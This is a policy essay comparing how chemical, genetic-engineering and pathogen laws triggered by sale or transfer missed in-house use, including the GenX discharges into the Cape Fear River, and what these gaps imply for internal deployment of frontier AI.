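# In-house use and deployment-triggered regulation: historical gaps and what they imply for frontier AI

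## What triggers a technology rule, and what counts as in-house use?

Under most laws on hazardous technologies, the duties to test, register, report or ask permission begin at a specific event after invention, such as the start of production, a shipment or a sale. This event is the rule's trigger. Many rules for chemicals, machines, medicines and investments are deployment-triggered, meaning that the duties begin when an organisation sells, releases or offers the technology to somebody else. These rules do not specify what duties apply to in-house use, where the maker keeps the technology and uses it itself.

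The question has come up again with artificial intelligence. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, use them internally before release and can choose never to release them. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) trace gaps in current AI rules to assumptions that lawmakers took from product regulation: that development ends before deployment starts, that risk comes from outside use, and that duties begin at market entry. These assumptions predate AI, and other industries have already experienced their effects.

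Biotechnology lawyers use "trigger" in a slightly different sense, to mean what determines which things a law covers. *Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques*, a comparison of national rules, contrasts "process-oriented" triggers, which depend on how a breeder made a plant, with "product-oriented" ones, which depend on the plant itself. For in-house use, when a law starts to apply usually matters more than which things it covers.

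### The main triggers

The possible triggers apply to a new technology in a rough order, starting with public funding. For example, the US National Institutes of Health made its safety guidelines for genetic engineering a condition of its research funding, so a company that took no public money had no federal duty to follow them.

A rule can also be triggered later, at manufacture. Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who plans to manufacture a new chemical to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days ahead. Under the same section, a "significant new use" is the trigger for chemicals already in production. The EPA designates these uses by rule after weighing factors such as volume and human exposure.

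A possession rule applies to anyone who holds the regulated item. The US federal regulation *Registration and related security risk assessments* forbids anyone to possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. The certificate covers one location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years. Major-accident laws are a looser version of a possession rule, since they apply only above a threshold quantity. A plant that holds more than the threshold for a chemical such as chlorine must plan for an accident, whether it plans to sell the chlorine or use it itself.

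Use can also trigger a rule. According to the British *UKCA implementation guidance* (2022), a manufacturer that builds machinery for its own use must meet the product requirements, including official marking, before first using it. EU law has a related concept, "putting into service", which in general product law means the end user's first use of a product for its intended purpose.

The remaining triggers involve a second party. Transfer is the broadest. For example, a firm may need a licence to ship certain machine tools abroad but not to run them in its own factory. Offering to the public is narrower. A company that sells shares to the public must normally register the offer and publish a prospectus, but it can often avoid both by raising the same sum privately from a few wealthy investors.

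Another trigger is sale, or in EU terms placing on the market. The European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), its handbook to EU product law, requires an offer or agreement between two or more persons to transfer ownership, possession or another property right in a product after its manufacture is complete. Payment is irrelevant, so a loan or a gift also counts. A company acting alone cannot meet this test, but it arguably does when it hands a machine to its own subsidiary, because the two are separate legal persons.

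### Why lawmakers so often chose sale

Sales create records. The British government's guidance *Placing manufactured products on the market in Great Britain* lists contracts of sale, invoices and shipping documents as the ordinary proof that a product has reached the market. An inspector can also buy the product in a shop. Kwon and Casper make the same point about AI. Releasing a system brings user reports, outside research, press coverage and attention from competitors, whereas regulators learn about internal systems mainly from what the company chooses to disclose.

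A sale also gives regulators a clear date for applying the rules. The 2016 edition of the European Commission's guide called placing a product on the market "the most decisive point in time" for applying EU product law, because that date determines which version of the requirements each individual unit must meet. When a firm keeps altering a machine on its own factory floor, regulators have no comparably clear date to use.

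Jurisdiction also helps explain why lawmakers tended to regulate goods for sale. The US Congress has no general power to legislate for safety, but it can regulate commerce among the states, which readily covers laws about goods for sale. EU product rules likewise exist partly to make a single market work. But US law can also apply without a sale. The Toxic Substances Control Act covers manufacture "for commercial purposes", and the US pathogen rules cover possession alone.

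Lawmakers also cared about who bears the risk. Separate workplace law makes employers responsible for their employees' safety, while customers have to take a product largely on trust. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) give protecting consumers from dangerous products as a central purpose, and the duties they describe apply to placing products on the market or making them available there. This reasoning is sound for household products such as toasters but works less well for a chemical plant, where a leak can injure neighbours who never bought anything.

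The sale trigger also exempts research, without having to define it. Under the British guidance, a product in pre-production testing counts as unfinished, so the marking rules do not yet apply. A firm may also show a prototype at a trade fair if experts operate it, the public has limited contact with it, and a sign warns that it does not meet the requirements. The rules apply once the firm gives finished products to consumers to try out.

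However, waiting until a chemical is on the market can make it harder to regulate. *In Anticipation*, a comparison of the toxic substances bills before Congress in 1976, warned that a producer who has marketed a chemical for some time can point to satisfied customers and to jobs. A judge reviewing a ban would then weigh those facts against harms that were still speculative. As *From Microbes to Men*, an early commentary on the resulting Act, explains, US law already screened pesticides before they reached the market. The Act extended "anticipatory" control to new industrial chemicals. The same concern probably applies to in-house use, because a factory that has built its process around a substance also has output and jobs to defend, even if it has never sold the substance.

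### One substance, three triggers

Suppose a company invents a toxic solvent. On day 1 a chemist makes five grams for experiments. On day 400 the company starts producing the solvent by the tonne at its plant to clean its own equipment. On day 900 it signs a contract to sell some of its stock, and the first drums leave a month later.

The table shows how the solvent is treated under a sale trigger like that in EU product law, a manufacture trigger like that in the Toxic Substances Control Act, and a possession trigger like that in the US pathogen rules. The possession column applies only if the regulator has already put the solvent on its list.

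| Day | Event | Sale trigger | Manufacture trigger | Possession trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemist makes five grams | No duty | Research exemption, if staff receive a warning of known risks | Company must already hold a certificate |
| 310 | 90 days remain before production | No duty | Last day to notify the regulator | Certificate conditions apply |
| 400 | Plant makes tonnes for its own cleaning | No duty | Production may start only if the regulator's review allows it | Certificate conditions apply |
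| 900 | Company signs the sale contract | Duties begin | Any limits from the review apply | Certificate conditions apply |

Under the sale trigger, the company can make and use the solvent at industrial scale for 500 days before any duty arises. If it never sells the solvent, no duty arises. Signing the sale contract is what triggers the duty, since the *Blue Guide* does not require a physical handover.

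The manufacture trigger applies to the same plant before it opens. The EPA summarises the duty as covering manufacture for a "non-exempt commercial purpose". Cleaning its own equipment is a commercial purpose for a manufacturer, so the plant is covered. The chemist's five grams are exempt because they are a small quantity made solely for research.

Possession is the strictest of the three triggers on these facts, which assume that the solvent is already on the regulator's list. That assumption is unrealistic for a new solvent, because a possession rule of this type covers only substances that a regulator has already identified as dangerous. If the regulator takes until day 1,500 to list the solvent, the duties begin on day 1,500. The manufacture trigger doesn't need a list of dangerous substances, because it applies to new chemicals as a class.

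### Four ways in which in-house use escapes

In the simplest case the trigger never occurs, as with the solvent plant under a sale rule. The same can happen under EU law when a firm makes a product for its own use. The *Blue Guide* does not treat this as placing the product on the market unless the particular law covers own-use manufacture, as the laws on machinery, measuring instruments and civil explosives do.

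The Commission kept the own-use exclusion in its revised guide, but an example in the same document appears to conflict with it. According to Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022), a law firm's note on the guide, the example suggests that a manufacturer places products on the market when it supplies them to its own employees.

In other cases, the trigger occurs but an exemption removes the duty. The research exemption in the Toxic Substances Control Act is wider than its name suggests because it extends to research "for the development of a product". Rules triggered by possession also have exemptions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for overlap select agents and toxins* (2010), a diagnostic laboratory that found a listed pathogen in a patient's specimen could be exempt from the registration rules if it met conditions that included transferring the pathogen as the rules required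 within seven days of identifying it.

Being exempt from a rule and never triggering it can look the same from outside, because in both cases the maker goes ahead without a permit. But an exemption usually comes with conditions. The chemist's employer, for example, has to keep the quantities small and tell the staff about the risks, or it loses the exemption. If a company never triggers the rule, the law sets no conditions, and the company does not have to explain to the regulator why the rule does not apply.

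A regulator may also claim the power to act but leave it unused, which lawyers call enforcement discretion. For decades the US Food and Drug Administration maintained that it could regulate medical tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, but it chose not to regulate most of them. This gives laboratories less security than a statutory exemption would, because the agency may change its policy without new legislation. It also gives the public less security, because a court may later decide that the agency never had a power it has hardly used.

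Finally, the operator may be its own regulator. In the US nuclear weapons programme, the same federal agency long ran the production sites and oversaw their safety. The rules under such an arrangement can be strict on paper, but no outsider has the authority to enforce them.

These routes can overlap, which makes gaps harder to close. Moving a trigger from sale back to manufacture brings the solvent plant under the law, but it also brings in laboratory research, which lawmakers then tend to exempt. How much in-house use the new rule covers depends on how broad that exemption is.

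### Internal deployment of AI

Internal deployment means making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. It differs from development because the system is doing real work. Internal deployment may precede a public release or last for the system's whole life.

The first sentence follows *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), whose wording other researchers have largely adopted. The requirement of real work comes from Kwon and Casper, and the point about duration comes from *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025).

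Pistillo collects several definitions of in-house use, which differ slightly on who can have access. Meta counts models "exclusively available to Meta personnel", while Acharya and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also allow for a few outside experts to whom the company gives access. The difference is small in practice but could matter under a transfer trigger, where giving access to a single outside tester may be enough to start the duties. The user can also be another AI system, since one system can call on another inside a company with little human involvement.

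The line between development and use is harder to draw. In the solvent example, use began on day 400, when the plant started up. Kwon and Casper note that an AI model may go from being an experiment to being something the company relies on without any moment that clearly counts as deployment, and that staff may keep retraining it and connecting it to new tools throughout. A model that writes code for its own successor is doing useful work and is also part of a research project. A use trigger, which applies to a home-made machine before anyone switches it on, would therefore need a definition of first use that has never been necessary in machinery law.

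## How did chemical laws miss substances that stayed inside the factory?

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies to give notice of new chemicals, including those they make for their own use. But several exemptions from this requirement apply to chemicals that stay in the factory or leave it only as waste. At one plant in North Carolina, a chemical of this kind flowed for decades into a river that supplies drinking water.

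### What section 5 covers and what it exempts

Legally, a chemical is "new" if it is not on the Inventory, the EPA's list of chemicals that companies make or process in the United States. The current federal rule, the eCFR's *Premanufacture Notification* (2026), defines manufacture for commercial purposes broadly enough to cover any amount of a chemical made for an "immediate or eventual commercial advantage", and even chemicals that form by accident while a company is making something else. An unwanted waste chemical counts because producing it is part of producing the intended product.

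The notice must describe how the company will use and dispose of the chemical. It must also give the number of workers exposed and the quantity released to the environment at each site the company controls. The EPA can then restrict or prohibit production, including when it has too little information to judge the risk.

The exemptions remove much of this breadth. The rule's stated reason for one group of them is that the chemicals are "not manufactured for distribution in commerce as chemical substances per se". This adds something like a sale test to a law that had none.

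By-products, which a company produces without any separate commercial intent, are exempt if the company makes no commercial use of them. Another provision exempts by-products whose only commercial use is as fuel, as waste for disposal or as a source of other chemicals.

Non-isolated intermediates are exempt too. An intermediate is a chemical that a plant makes only to turn it into another one, and it is non-isolated while it stays in the reaction vessel and the connected equipment. If the plant moves it to a storage tank, the exemption ends, even if the tank is in the same building. This limit is sensible because stored intermediates can be very dangerous. The gas that escaped at Bhopal in 1984 was a stored intermediate. The exemption for unused by-products has no such limit and applies even if the by-product goes down the drain.

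The research exemption comes with more duties. It allows only small quantities, meaning no more than the research reasonably needs, though the rule sets no figure. A technically qualified person must use the chemical or directly supervise its use. Before warning its staff, the company must review what it already knows about health risks, such as bad reactions among people exposed to the chemical or warnings from a supplier, but it does not have to run new tests. It can skip the review if the work is done only in laboratories that follow prudent practices for chemicals of unknown toxicity. If it sends samples to outside researchers, it must tell them in writing that the samples are for research only and what risks are known.

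With some exceptions, a company loses the exemption if any of the chemical is used for a commercial purpose other than research. Under one generous exception, the company may burn what is left over as fuel or turn it into other chemicals for commercial use.

Stix and colleagues cite these duties as a case of government oversight before a product reaches the market, and draw on them in their proposals for AI companies, but they probably overstate the oversight the rule provides. The company assesses the risk itself and, according to EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, does not have to apply for the exemption, so the agency may never learn of the research. Stix and colleagues also say the duties apply to non-commercial research, such as a university's, which the rule exempts outright.

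Their other example, test marketing, is a better case of oversight. To test a new chemical with a limited number of customers, a company has to apply to the EPA and show that the trial will not present an unreasonable risk. The agency has 45 days to decide and can attach conditions. It reviews a chemical that a few customers will try, but not one that a company keeps for its own research.

### Chemicals already on the list

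The notice duty also excludes chemicals on the Inventory, no matter how little is known about their effects. The Inventory began with chemicals already in production when the Act took effect, so older chemicals were less likely to have been reviewed.

The EPA can write a significant new use rule for these chemicals, and such a rule can govern conditions inside a factory. In 1987 it wrote one for HFPO, a raw material for fluorinated chemicals. Companies could keep using HFPO as an intermediate in an enclosed process, but had to notify the agency before any other new use. A process with accidental leaks still counts as enclosed if the company takes measures to prevent exposure and contamination.

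The HFPO rule was difficult to enforce without inspecting plants. In the United States and West Virginia's *Complaint* (2026) against the chemical company Chemours, the federal government alleges that the Fayetteville Works plant in North Carolina released about 256,000 pounds of HFPO between 2012 and 2016, and argues that a process with emissions this large was not enclosed. State air regulators already had the figures, but the EPA reviewed them only after it inspected the plant in 2017.

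### The European route

Europe's Sixth Amendment (Directive 79/831/EEC, 1979) required manufacturers to notify the authorities before placing a new chemical on the market, so it did not cover chemicals that a company used only on its own site.

The REACH regulation of 2006 moved the trigger. Anyone who manufactures or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year has to register it, whether or not they sell it. In this respect REACH goes further than the American law, because it also applies to chemicals that were in use before it took effect. In another respect it is narrower, since section 5 has no general one-tonne floor. (The United States does have a separate exemption for small production runs, which the eCFR's *Premanufacture Notification Exemptions* (2026) sets at 10,000 kilograms a year or less.)

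REACH makes its own allowances for in-house use. Non-isolated intermediates are outside the regulation. An isolated intermediate that stays on the site must be registered, but the manufacturer can mostly rely on information it already has, provided it keeps the substance rigorously contained throughout its life. Research to develop a product or a production process can be exempt from registration for five years if the company notifies the European Chemicals Agency, so the regulator at least knows the work is going on.

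REACH also exempts by-products unless someone imports them or places them on the market. The European law is therefore no stricter than the American one on the exemption that mattered most in North Carolina.

### PFOA, a chemical older than the law

The chemicals at issue are PFAS, a large family of fluorinated compounds that persist in the environment for a very long time. The chemical company DuPont used one of them, PFOA, as a processing aid to make its products, Teflon and similar plastics. According to the United States and West Virginia, PFAS, including PFOA, were present at DuPont's Washington Works plant in West Virginia from the 1940s onward. Since PFOA was in use well before 1976, DuPont never had to file a premanufacture notice for it.

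Section 8(e) of the Act did apply. It requires a manufacturer that obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to report it to the EPA, whether or not the chemical is new or has been sold. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. Nakayama's *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (2005), a memorandum from the EPA's head of enforcement, describes the deal as settling allegations that DuPont had withheld such information, along with data the agency had requested under waste law.

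The following year DuPont agreed to offer clean water or treatment to people near the plant whose drinking water contained at least 0.50 parts per billion of PFOA (EPA, 2009). The reporting duty applied to a chemical used in-house, but it depended on the company to report bad news about its own process. By the time of the settlement, the plant had used the chemical for about half a century.

### GenX, a product and a by-product

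DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, a name that covers an acid and its ammonium salt. GenX counted as new under the law, so it went through the review that PFOA had missed. DuPont filed its notices on 30 June 2008.

The EPA was worried that GenX would persist in the environment, might build up in people and wildlife, and could become a major substitute for PFOA. The agency's reviewers also interpreted the existing tests more cautiously than the scientists who had run them. In a 28-day study of male rats, the investigators put the highest dose without harmful effects at 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while the EPA's reviewer put it at 0.3.

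In January 2009, EPA and DuPont agreed to the *Consent Order and Determinations Supporting Consent Order*, which allowed production if DuPont captured, destroyed or recycled 99% of the GenX in its wastewater and air emissions. DuPont could sell only to customers that did the same, and had to complete further toxicity studies before its output passed certain limits. Workers had to wear gloves, and respirators where they might inhale the chemicals. These rules governed conduct inside the factory and applied before anyone outside had bought the product.

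However, the order exempted GenX that arose only as a by-product, and GenX that had no commercial purpose apart from the product it came with. The exemptions mattered because Fayetteville Works was already producing GenX unintentionally. According to United States and West Virginia, the site's process for making Nafion, a material for industrial membranes, had generated GenX since it started up in 1980, along with a closely related compound that turns into GenX on contact with water. The waste ended up in the Cape Fear River. By this account, the plant had already been releasing GenX for 28 years in 2008, when the law treated it as a new chemical.

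The company collected wastewater from the area that made GenX as a product and sent it off site for disposal, but wastewater from the Nafion area went into the river through a terracotta pit and a series of outfalls. DuPont spun off Chemours in 2015, and Chemours took over the plant and continued these discharges until November 2017.

The EPA did little to check even the part of the plant that its order covered. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Toxic Substances Control Act Consent Orders Need Better Coordination* (2020) found that until June 2017 the agency had relied on tracking and reviewing information the manufacturer submitted. The regional office responsible for inspections did not know the order existed. The headquarters enforcement office, which would be responsible for checking compliance, had not reviewed the 99% requirement before the EPA agreed to it.

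Earlier inspections might not have stopped the Nafion discharges. After a full inspection, the EPA sent Chemours a notice of violation in 2019 that cited no breach of the 2009 order at Fayetteville. That would be expected if the discharges fell under the by-product exemption, though the agency said it was still investigating.

### How the discharges came to light

Scientists outside the company, including EPA researchers, found GenX in river samples taken between 2012 and 2014 and published the results in 2016. State officials later described the PFAS levels in the study as exceptionally high. The public mostly learned of the contamination in June 2017, when the *StarNews* of Wilmington reported that GenX was in local drinking water. That report also led to the EPA's first inspection under the order (Woolverton, 2020, *The Fayetteville Observer*).

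Wilmington is about 100 miles downstream of the plant. The river was the main water source for a utility serving about 200,000 people in and around the city, according to the Associated Press (2017). At the time there was no legal limit for GenX in drinking water. North Carolina's health department later set a goal of 140 nanograms per litre to protect the most vulnerable people, according to North Carolina DEQ, the state's environment department. The EPA did not issue a national limit until 2024.

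The state acted quickly once the discharges were public, suing Chemours in September 2017 and announcing that it would suspend part of the plant's water permit. Chemours cut the pipe carrying the Nafion wastewater on 29 November, the day before the suspension took effect.

The lawsuit ended in a consent order in February 2019. *Consent Decree for The Chemours Company* (North Carolina Office of the Governor and Office of the Attorney General, 2026), a letter about a later federal settlement, sets out the 2019 order's main terms. Chemours had to stop discharging process wastewater, install equipment to cut air emissions and supply clean water to owners of contaminated private wells. The order did not cover public water systems. It also required Chemours to test its emissions and wastewater comprehensively and to develop ways of detecting previously unstudied PFAS, because one of its main purposes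 was to close the gap between what the company and the state knew.

The air emissions had spread the contamination well beyond the river. The state's 2018 draft order, reproduced in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *GenX 2018 Consent Order SELC breakdown* (2018), called for Chemours to cut annual emissions of GenX and other PFAS by at least 99% from their earlier level. State officials say that PFAS from the plant have contaminated groundwater in ten counties and that the full extent is not yet known.

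The federal case came much later, in June 2026, when the Justice Department filed its complaint together with a proposed settlement. EPA values the settlement at $450 million, and it also covers plants in West Virginia and New Jersey. It would require Chemours to control 99.5% of GenX compounds at Fayetteville. North Carolina has objected that this requirement might not lead to any further reductions at the plant, and that the settlement offers the state's residents no drinking-water relief. Chemours (2026) says the settlement recognises improvements the company had already begun.

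### Was this a job for water permits?

One could reply that the chemical law had no gap here. The Clean Water Act forbids anyone to discharge a pollutant into navigable waters without a permit, whether the pollutant is a product or a by-product. A lawmaker could reasonably leave waste out of a law on new chemicals if another law already covers it. On this view, water regulation failed at Fayetteville, and a broader notice duty would only have produced more paperwork.

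The federal government alleges that the discharges were illegal under the Clean Water Act. The plant had held a water permit since 1977, and the state renewed it repeatedly. The state therefore had the power to act, and each renewal gave it a chance to ask what was in the water.

But the permit system relied on applicants to say what was in their wastewater. The permits of 2007, 2012 and 2015 required monthly monitoring for PFOA but did not mention any other PFAS. According to the United States and West Virginia, the applications for the 2012 and 2015 permits and the renewal application of April 2016 did not specify the GenX discharges from the Nafion area, although Chemours knew about them. North Carolina says the companies did not disclose the site's PFAS in any wastewater application before 2017.

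What the applications left out also matters legally. Under a doctrine that lawyers call the permit shield, a company can be protected from liability for a pollutant that its permit does not list, as long as it adequately disclosed the pollutant to the regulator. The state's 2017 lawsuit addressed the point directly. As quoted by ACOEL, the American College of Environmental Lawyers, it alleged that none of the applications contained the word GenX or "any chemical name, formula, or CAS number" that would identify it. (A CAS number is a standard code for a chemical.)

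These accounts come mostly from governments that were suing the company, and the state may have known more than they suggest. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, reports that DuPont told state officials it knew about GenX releases and was adding treatment capacity to stop them, and that the officials chose not to investigate. The federal complaint also records that in August 2014 the state noted "some evidence" of PFAS other than PFOA in the plant's discharges. If so, the regulators missed a chance to ask questions, though a general assurance that a company is fixing a problem is not the same as naming a chemical and its source in a permit application.

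A permit can name a chemical without limiting its discharge. The 2003 permit for the West Virginia plant required DuPont to sample its discharges for PFOA but set no limit on them. To set a limit, a permit writer needs to know roughly how much of a chemical is safe, and for an obscure compound there may be no studies. A premanufacture review can supply them, as it did when the EPA ordered toxicity tests on GenX. Before then, GenX had gone without such a review since 1980 because it was a by-product. The water law covered the discharge, but the chemical law's exemption for by-products made those enforcing the water law less likely to know what to look for.

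The EPA could have learned about the by-product releases in 2008, when DuPont filed a notice for GenX as a product. The federal government argues that DuPont then had to report all the GenX releases it knew of at its own sites, and that it left out those from the Nafion process. If that is right, the by-product exemption doesn't excuse the omission. With a full report, the EPA would have learned that GenX was already going into the Cape Fear River before it agreed to the 99% requirement, and nine years before the people of Wilmington read about it in the newspaper. The 2026 complaint asks the court to send the original decision back to the EPA so the agency can reconsider it with the missing information.

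## Which laboratories did the first rules on genetic engineering and dangerous pathogens leave out?

The first American rules on genetic engineering left out most private laboratories because they applied only to those with federal research grants. The first rules on dangerous pathogens applied only to shipments, so a laboratory that already had anthrax in its freezer did not have to tell anyone. Congress closed that gap within a year of the anthrax letters of 2001. The gap for privately funded research has lasted for fifty years, and a company that pays for its own experiments is still largely outside the federal rules on risky biology unless it works with a listed pathogen.

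### A safety code for grant holders

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. This recombinant DNA could make a bacterium produce insulin, but some of the scientists feared it could also make a harmless bacterium infectious. They called for a pause on certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California to work out safety standards. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the results into its Guidelines, which banned some experiments and set containment levels for others.

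The original NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA bound only research that NIH supported, according to Johnson's briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982). NIH later extended them to whole institutions. Under its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994), a university with any NIH support for recombinant DNA work had to apply the rules to all such work, including projects that a company paid for. The penalty for a breach was the loss of NIH money, which was a serious threat to universities but not to companies that had never had a grant.

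Both critics and NIH's director knew about the omission. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a history of the period, lists research without government sponsorship among the worries that critics raised before NIH published the Guidelines. Fredrickson, the NIH director, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that NIH supported "most but by no means all" of the affected research.

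### The bills of 1977 and 1978

Fredrickson chaired a committee of federal agencies that first looked for an existing law to cover everyone else. The candidates included workplace safety law, a public health statute and the Toxic Substances Control Act, then only a few months old. Fredrickson (1977) told the Senate in *Summary Statement* that a subcommittee of representatives from the regulatory agencies, with help from agency lawyers, had found that no law or combination of laws would clearly cover all uses of recombinant DNA.

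The committee therefore recommended a new law regulating the "production or use" of recombinant DNA. It chose this wording because a law covering only research would have led to disputes about where research ended and pilot production began. Laboratories would need a licence and would have to register their projects, regardless of who funded the work.

Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's version in April 1977 and then rewrote it heavily. Many researchers had asked Congress that spring for uniform national rules that would also cover industry, but they disliked the result. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that the Senate bill would have set up an 11-member national commission on which six members could not be biologists. Scientific organisations lobbied hard against this and other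 bills. One Senate bill and one House bill got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full chamber. A more modest bill in 1980 would only have required people outside the Guidelines to notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on it.

The scientists' lobbying was only part of the reason. Experts on infection, whom NIH had largely failed to consult at first, thought it unlikely that anyone could turn the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic pathogen. About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used that strain, and in 1981 NIH exempted work with it. Johnson reported a widespread belief by then that early risk estimates were exaggerated. Fredrickson, who had asked for a law in 1977, soon hoped nobody would try again to pass one, and complained of the "medieval features" that kept reappearing in the bills.

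### The voluntary scheme for companies

In May 1979 NIH's own Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favour of making the Guidelines mandatory for institutions without NIH funding. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, chose a voluntary scheme instead, and NIH added it to the Guidelines in January 1980. Under the scheme, a company that wanted to grow more than ten litres of a recombinant culture could submit its plans to the committee for review, much as a grant holder would.

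The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, examined the scheme in 1981 and found several problems. The committee had been reviewing industrial applications since September 1979 but had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981. Companies could withhold information they considered a trade secret, even when the health department disagreed. Some committee members objected to discussing applications in private and stayed away from those sessions, so the committee lost some of its expertise. Once NIH had approved a project, the company's own biosafety committee decided whether the plant met the required standard. NIH's advisers could visit only to gather information and could not penalize any breach they found.

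Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds". She objected that the committee would be approving projects it had no authority over.

Companies still had reasons to comply. If an accident led to a lawsuit, a court would probably treat the Guidelines as the standard of reasonable care. Drug makers already used similar containment to keep their products clean, and the industry wanted to avoid a statute. Johnson found that most companies had decided to follow the Guidelines. The Office of Technology Assessment was more worried about later entrants, who would be behind their competitors and would not have experienced the period when legislation seemed inevitable.

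There is little evidence that the gap did harm in these years. The Office knew of three violations of the Guidelines, none of which had threatened health or the environment. It declined to conclude that compliance was good, since other violations might have gone undiscovered or unreported. The lack of reports is even weaker evidence that companies complied, because nobody was inspecting them to enforce the rules.

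### Places where private laboratories were covered

In 1976, without waiting for Congress, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend their riskier recombinant DNA experiments while a board of citizens studied the question. As Time's *Doomsday* reported, the council passed an ordinance in February 1977 that let the work resume under standards slightly stricter than NIH's. The ordinance applied to recombinant DNA work anywhere in the city, so companies had the same duties as Harvard. It does not seem to have driven the industry away, since the biotechnology company Biogen opened laboratories in Cambridge a few years later.

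A city ordinance applies only within the city. Fredrickson considered a patchwork of local rules one of the most serious threats to the research, and some supporters of a federal law wanted it to bar cities from setting stricter standards.

Britain used workplace law. Regulations made in 1978 under the Health and Safety at Work Act required anyone planning genetic manipulation to notify the Health and Safety Executive and a national advisory group beforehand. The duty applied to the work itself, whether a research council or a drug company funded it. The American agencies had considered using their own workplace statute for the same purpose but decided that it would not clearly cover all such work.

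The European Community adopted a directive on the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms in 1990 and replaced it in 2009 with Directive 2009/41/EC. Contained use includes modifying, growing, storing and destroying the organisms, with barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. The user must assess the risk, place the work in one of four classes and notify the national authority before using the premises for the first time. Work in the two highest classes cannot begin until the authority consents. Further projects in the lowest class can go ahead without another notice if the user has already notified the authority of the site.

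A separate directive covers releasing modified organisms and placing them on the market. EU lawmakers thus gave in-house use its own rules, with duties that increase with the organism's danger, and did not have to extend a product law to cover it.

### Risky pathogen research

US restrictions on gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, also depended on federal funding. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It asked privately funded researchers to stop too, but could not require them to. In 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a special review of proposals before it funded them. The review did not cover research that companies funded themselves.

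A May 2024 policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, combined that review with the oversight of other research that people could misuse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), institutions had already prepared for the policy when President Trump signed an order on 5 May to revise or replace it.

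The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) was the first of these documents to address privately funded research directly. It gave officials 180 days, until the start of November 2025, to put in place a strategy for monitoring and restricting dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal funding. If they lacked the legal authority, they were to draft a legislative proposal by the same deadline.

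The replacement policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026 and is still a funding rule. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires an independent body to review borderline proposals. In a footnote, the government accepts that stopping such research at all US organisations would take a new statute. The policy leaves privately funded work to a group of agencies that "will" explore the options, although the deadline for a strategy on that work had passed more than eight months earlier.

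The policy does cover some privately funded research, because it applies to institutions that also receive federal money. A university with federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research against the government's definitions, and each year it must report any dangerous or borderline gain-of-function work funded by others. If it breaks the rules, it can lose eligibility for federal life-science funds for up to five years. Institutions without federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, and the government warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of future grants and contracts. That warning might persuade a small company that hopes for a federal grant, but it gives a well-financed company with no such plans little reason to change anything.

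Some microbiologists think the policy already covers too much. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, reports that the American Society for Microbiology said shutting down such broadly defined research would impede the country's response to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for investment in safe facilities and training instead of a ban. If the definitions are too broad, a statute that applied them to every laboratory would do more harm, which is a reason to fix them first. But this does not explain why a laboratory's funding should decide whether it must follow them.

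Two other 2026 policies have similar limits. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the old Guidelines with a policy on all biohazards. This would cover more kinds of research, but an NIH policy cannot give the agency authority over companies that take no federal money. In November, the White House issued a policy that will require recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines for making it, from certified suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences.

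A laboratory that prints its own DNA on a benchtop machine never places an order that a supplier could screen, so a rule about orders would miss it. Under the new policy, the machine must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that privately funded laboratories can still buy from anyone. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier.

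### From shipping to possession

The main exception is the federal programme for "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. It applies to private as well as public laboratories, but for its first few years it regulated only transfers of these agents.

A 1995 case led to the transfer rules. Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio, posed as the representative of a legitimate laboratory and ordered plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection, a nonprofit supplier of microbes. The supplier sent him three vials, which the authorities recovered. It was not a crime for a private person to have plague bacteria at home, so prosecutors had to charge Harris over the false statements in his order, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

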